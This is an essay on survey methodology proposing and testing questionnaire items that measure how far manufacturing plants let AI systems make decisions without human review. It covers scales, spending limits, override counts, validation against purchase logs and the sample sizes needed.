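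Each row also needs a box for "did not arise". The U.S. Census Bureau tells MOPS respondents to choose the closest answer when none fits. A foundry that gave no large raises last year would probably tick "a person decides", and it would look the same in the data as a foundry where a manager considered thirty large raises.

### Four steps instead of "both"

The original answers are "only at this establishment", "only at headquarters" and "both". Replacing the two places with people and AI would give "only people", "only AI" and "both", and the last answer would be even less informative than it is now.

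In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants in a project that relied heavily on AI reported who had proposed the options for various decisions and who had selected among them. In 55.4 percent of decisions about methods, AI proposed and a person selected. AI made the final choice in only 9.2 percent. For more than half of these decisions, a respondent could reasonably tick either "only people" or "both", depending on whether she thought that proposing counts as deciding. The 9.2 percent could be too low, because the participants were judging their own work and may have liked to think that they had the last word, but the questions would still need to separate proposing from selecting.

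The repaired question has four steps:

> Which description best fits most of these decisions at this establishment in 2026?
>
> 1. A person decides without AI.
> 2. AI recommends, and a person decides each case.
> 3. AI decides, and people review some cases.
> 4. AI decides, and nobody routinely reviews the cases.

A note under step 2 should say that a person who approves a whole batch with one click has not decided each case. Without the note, a buyer who releases 300 orders at once would probably choose step 2, because her name is on all of them.

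A plant may also have a program that reorders bolts whenever stock falls below 200. No person decides and the program doesn't learn, so none of the four steps applies. A separate box, "a fixed rule decides, without AI", would cover this case. Respondents can probably tell fixed rules from AI. According to McElheran and colleagues, the definition of predictive analytics helped people in trial interviews for the 2021 wave separate programs that learn by themselves from older ones that follow rules. The question also needs a "Don't know" box.

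*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked 1,193 software developers to describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI involved, then sorted the answers into five levels of AI autonomy. Open answers have the same advantage here as in the World Management Survey, but somebody has to code every reply. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked people to choose the "optimal way" to make a decision from a list. Both studies measure what people want rather than what happens in practice. A manager who believes that people should make hiring decisions may report that they do, so the draft question names a year and refers to most cases.

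The wording of step 4 is cautious for a related reason. One question in the 2015 interviews had "all the data we need" as its top answer. Most respondents found it hard to believe they could ever have all the data, and ticked "a great deal" instead. Managers may similarly avoid an answer such as "AI decides everything", even where it is true.

Location becomes a second question, which only plants at steps 2 to 4 answer:

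> Where do the people work who can change what this AI system is allowed to do, or switch it off?

The answer choices are this establishment, headquarters, both, the supplier of the system, and "don't know". For a pricing program that headquarters bought and nobody checks, a respondent would mark step 4 for who decides and "headquarters" for who controls the program. The U.S. Census Bureau made a similar change in 2025. It replaced one question that combined AI technologies and their uses with separate questions on techniques and on business functions, hoping to make the concepts clearer and get better answers.

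### The largest sum a system can commit

The original item covers how much a plant could spend on a capital asset without authorisation from headquarters. If the survey team only replaced the plant with "an AI system", the answer for an agent that orders $3,000 of bearings at a time would be zero, because it never buys capital assets. Where the plant manager signs every order, the respondent might report the manager's own limit, because the question covers only authorisation from headquarters.

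A better version would be:

> In 2026, what was the largest amount an AI system could commit in one transaction at this establishment without a person's approval? Include orders, price quotes, refunds and credit.

The first answer option would be "nothing, because a person approved every transaction". The next two, up to $99 and $100 to $999, would split the lowest MOPS band, "under $1,000", and the survey's original tenfold bands would follow. "No limit" needs its own box, because a company that deliberately allowed $500,000 differs from one that never thought about a limit.

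Software can also get around a limit by making many small transactions. An agent with a $5,000 limit per order can commit $200,000 a day by placing 40 orders. A plant manager could split her purchases too, but she would not have the time to do it on that scale. The item needs a follow-up question about the largest total the system could commit in a day.

### The last 100 recommendations

MOPS has no item on how often people overrule anyone. The closest question is a follow-up in the World Management Survey about how often headquarters agrees when a plant wants to hire. It could be adapted to ask "How often do staff override the AI system?", with answers from "never" to "often", but one manager may call five overrides in a hundred "often" and another "rarely".

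Counting avoids that problem:

> Think of the last 100 recommendations that AI made about purchases. About how many did a person change or reject?

The count is clearer but still ambiguous. In a simplified, hypothetical example, the answer is "4" at two plants, and a buyer who checks a recommendation always notices if it is wrong.

| | Careful plant | Careless plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among the 100 | 4 | 40 |
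| Recommendations that a person checks | 100 | 10 |
| Recommendations that a person changes | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong orders that go through | 0 | 36 |

A low override rate can mean that the model gives good advice or that the reviewer is inattentive. A high rate is also ambiguous. The car-parts managers who changed 48 percent of their model's recommendations may have known their stores better than the model did, or they may have been meddling.

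A follow-up question would distinguish these two plants: "About how many of those 100 did a person check against other information?" Accurate answers would be 100 and 10, but the careless buyer has a strong incentive to exaggerate and may not realise how little she checks.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a more reliable measure, which is to plant flawed proposals and report the share that staff override. If researchers slipped 20 flawed orders into each plant's queue, the careful buyer would reject all 20 and the careless one about two. Somebody would have to cancel the other 18 before they shipped, and buyers who knew about the test would probably check orders more carefully for a while. A statistics office can't run this test at 50,000 plants, but researchers could run it at a few dozen that volunteer, to find out whether answers to the survey question reflect what buyers actually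 do.

*From Automation to Augmentation* suggests recording whether a firm has a procedure for resolving disagreements between people and AI. Managers would find that easier to answer than a question asking for a count, but a firm can have a procedure that nobody uses.

### A definition that leaves the objective open

The 2021 definition of AI includes the assumption that humans determine the system's objective, which a survey about authority shouldn't take for granted. Ending the Bureau's sentence after the word "decisions" would fix this.

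The questionnaire in the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms* describes AI as working towards "specific goals" and leaves open who chose them. But it also describes AI as acting "with some degree of autonomy". This survey should omit that phrase, because respondents might leave out systems that only make recommendations, which would lead to an undercount of step 2.

The Bureau included its clause to reassure respondents, but familiar examples might do that too. Participants in the survey behind *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* read a short primer that listed systems such as self-driving cars and told them not to think of HAL 9000 or Skynet. It also excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence". A form meant for several waves should avoid that last exclusion, because what seems unrealistic in one wave may be in use by the next. Two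 factory examples would be safer, such as a program that learns to schedule jobs and an agent that orders parts.

### Two plants that change places

The answers to the four-step question could be combined into an index. The simplest scoring follows the U.S. Census Bureau's rule for the management score and spaces the steps evenly, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose a bottling plant makes each type of decision as many times a year as a furniture factory does.

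| Decision | Times a year | Bottling plant | Furniture factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning down applicants | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Raises of 10% or more | 20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Prices | 480 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Materials and supplies | 4,000 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Scheduling | 15,000 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Passing or scrapping products | 30,000 | 1 | 0 |
| *Index with equal weights* | | *0.28* | *0.39* |
| *Index weighted by frequency* | | *0.80* | *0.04* |

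The furniture factory has handed over more authority to AI if every type of decision counts equally, but the bottling plant has handed over more than 18 times as much if decisions are weighted by how often they come up. Both calculations are correct. Weighting by frequency shows what share of the decisions software makes, but it counts scrapping a bottle the same as rejecting an applicant. It also makes the index depend almost entirely on scheduling and inspection, which account for 90 percent of the decisions.

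Spacing the steps evenly is another choice that affects the result. Suppose a researcher only wants to know whether AI decides, so she scores steps 1 and 2 as 0 and steps 3 and 4 as 1. With equal weights, both plants then score 2 out of 6.

The right weights for an index depend on what researchers are worried about, so no test can establish them. Someone studying discrimination would care most about decisions on applicants, while someone studying the loss of shop-floor skills would care about scheduling. Publishing the share of plants at each step, separately for each decision, would be better. Those shares also keep the same meaning from wave to wave, unlike a standardised index.

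### Interviews with trial respondents

Cognitive interviews come first because they are cheap and can show that a question is unusable. Pick and Brennan's protocol would need few changes. The respondent answers the draft questions while thinking aloud. The interviewer then asks her to restate each question in her own words, explain how she reached her answer, say which records she would look at, and rate her confidence from 1 to 5.

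For questions about AI, the interviewer should also ask which system the respondent had in mind and what would have happened if nobody had looked at its output. The second question is more useful because a respondent who ticked "AI recommends, and a person decides each case" may explain that an order would have gone out at five o'clock anyway.

Respondents could also classify short written cases, such as the buyer who approves 300 orders with one click, the fixed rule for bolts, and a clerk who orders whatever a chatbot suggests. Because everybody sees the same facts, any disagreement about the right step must come from the wording, not from differences between plants. The interviewer should save these cases until the respondent has answered for her own plant, because discussing AI agents first could change what she counts as AI. In 2015, a conversation about manufacturing was enough to change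 what accountants understood by "data".

About 30 interviews, roughly as many as the Bureau held for the 2015 wave, would be enough to find the common misunderstandings. If one respondent in ten misreads a question, there is about a 4 percent chance that none of the 30 interviews will reveal it, but that chance rises to 40 percent if only three in a hundred misread it. Errors of that size matter a lot when only a few plants in a hundred actually let AI decide without review, so the interviews can't be the only test.

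### Two people at the same plant

In the next test, the plant manager and someone who works with the software every day, such as a scheduler or a buyer, would answer the questions separately within a few weeks of each other. This would deliberately recreate what happened by mistake in 2010, when about 500 plants answered MOPS twice.

The usual measure, the share of respondent pairs who agree, would be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of plants let AI set prices without routine review, and that each respondent has a 3 percent chance of answering incorrectly. The pairs would agree 94 percent of the time, mostly because both say no. But when the first respondent says yes, the second would say yes only 62 percent of the time. The 62 percent figure is the one to report because it indicates how far to trust a yes.

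In a sample of 500 plants, only about 38 first respondents would say yes, so the 62 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. It would be more efficient to seek a second respondent at every plant where the first reports step 3 or 4, and at a random selection of the others.

The two respondents can also share a mistake, for instance if both believe that a colleague on the night shift still checks the prices.

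### Answers against records

In its methodology for 2021, the Bureau says that measuring errors of this kind precisely would take "special experiments or access to independent data". Some companies have such data. Purchasing records are probably the best source, because an ordering system usually records who or what created each order, who approved it and when, and the amount.

Researchers could use a year of orders to calculate the share that went out without anyone's approval, the largest unapproved order, and how many of the last 100 recommendations somebody changed, then compare these figures with the manager's answers. If a manager reports a limit of $1,000 but the log contains forty unapproved orders above $8,000, the system isn't enforcing the limit she reported.

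Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, show that researchers can use records to measure delegated authority on a large scale. They analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini interactions by 6,304 people in the United States and India, and classified how much authority over financial decisions users gave the AI. People mostly wanted information or help in forming a judgement and rarely let the AI carry out a transaction. The records cover consumers, though, and a conversation, unlike an order log, doesn't necessarily show what the person did next.

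Logs can overstate or understate how much control people have. A buyer who approves 300 orders in a minute spends a fifth of a second on each, but the log still contains 300 approvals. A manager who stops an order by phoning the supplier leaves no record in the system. Researchers should therefore rely on the log for amounts and counts of changes, and interview the buyer when the log seems to contradict her answer about who decides.

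Companies that volunteer their logs will tend to have good records and little to hide. If their managers answer badly, managers elsewhere probably do worse, but good results from volunteers would be weak evidence about other firms.

### The split test and the number of plants

Interviews can't show how much the clause about human objectives changes the results, so a pilot survey should randomly assign each plant one of the two definitions and run both versions at the same time. The two forms have to be otherwise identical, including the examples.

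Small changes in a question's wording can affect survey results more than real changes in firms do. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of US firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 to 17 percent when the Bureau widened its main AI question in November 2025, and attributes the jump to the question rather than a sudden surge in use. That explanation had to be inferred from a before-and-after comparison, whereas a split test would measure the effect of the wording directly.

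How many plants are needed depends on the size of the change that researchers want to detect. Suppose that 5 percent of plants let AI make some decision without routine review in one wave and 7 percent do in the next. The 5 percent is a guess, but it is of a believable size. The figures in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* imply that about 6 percent of all firms use AI for more than augmenting tasks. The number of plants needed in each wave is

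n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a "significant" difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the survey an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting the rise if it is real. The two products are the variances of a yes-or-no answer at 5 and 7 percent. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a smaller change takes a much larger sample. A rise from 5 to 6 percent would need about 8,200 plants in each wave.

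The formula assumes a simple random sample. MOPS oversamples large plants and weights the answers afterwards, which usually makes estimates less precise. If this raises the variance by half, each wave needs about 3,300 responses. At the 2021 response rate of 67.6 percent, the Bureau would have to contact about 4,900 plants, less than a tenth of the MOPS sample. A private team would find it harder, because a split test with 3,300 responses per version needs 6,600 in total, more than the executive panel of Yotzov and colleagues had in four countries.

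Wrong answers raise the number of plants needed again. If 3 percent of the plants that should answer yes and 3 percent of those that should answer no tick the wrong box, the survey would show 7.7 and 9.6 percent instead of 5 and 7, and would need about 3,500 plants per wave even with a simple random sample. A change in the error rate would be worse, because it could look like a real increase. If the true share stayed at 5 percent while the share of other plants that wrongly say yes rose from 3 to 5 percent, the published figure would also go from 7.7 to 9.6 percent. Surveying more plants would not help tell the two apart, so the second-respondent study has to run alongside every wave, not just the first.

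The same arithmetic applies to the two definitions. With 2,200 plants in each group, researchers would probably notice if the clause changed the share by two points. Finding no difference would be less conclusive. If both groups reported about 5 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.3 points, so the clause could still be causing the survey to miss one in five of the plants that let AI decide.

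### What would count against each question

A team that has spent a year on a question will be tempted to explain away a poor result, so it should write down before testing which results would make it drop or rewrite the question. The cut-offs in this table are judgements, and another team might reasonably choose different ones.

| Question | Result that would count against using it |
|---|---|
| List of decisions | More than a third of plants mark "did not arise" for a decision |
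| Four-step scale | After one revision, interviewees still put the same written case on different steps, or fewer than half of second respondents confirm a "yes" at step 4 |
| Who can change the system or switch it off | "Don't know" is the most common answer among plants at steps 3 and 4 |
| Largest sum without approval | At more than one plant in five, logs contain unapproved transactions above the reported limit |
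| Changes to the last 100 recommendations | Reported counts don't rise and fall with the logged counts, or plants that report checking everything miss most of the planted errors |
| Shorter definition of AI | More respondents leave the questions blank, or their answers match the records less well than those of the other group |
| Single index | Different reasonable weights put many pairs of plants in a different order |

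If a higher share of plants report that AI decides when given the shorter definition, that alone would not favour it, because the extra reports could be mistakes. Only checking them against the records can settle whether they are. If the two versions perform equally well, the Bureau should keep the 2021 wording so that results can be compared with the earlier wave.

The question about the last 100 recommendations is the most likely to fail, because few managers keep that count and the managers whose answers matter most pay the least attention. If it fails, researchers should drop it from the form and study overrides only at plants that can supply records. The four-step question depends less on memory, because a manager only needs to know how decisions are normally made. Researchers should try it first if a survey has room for only one question.
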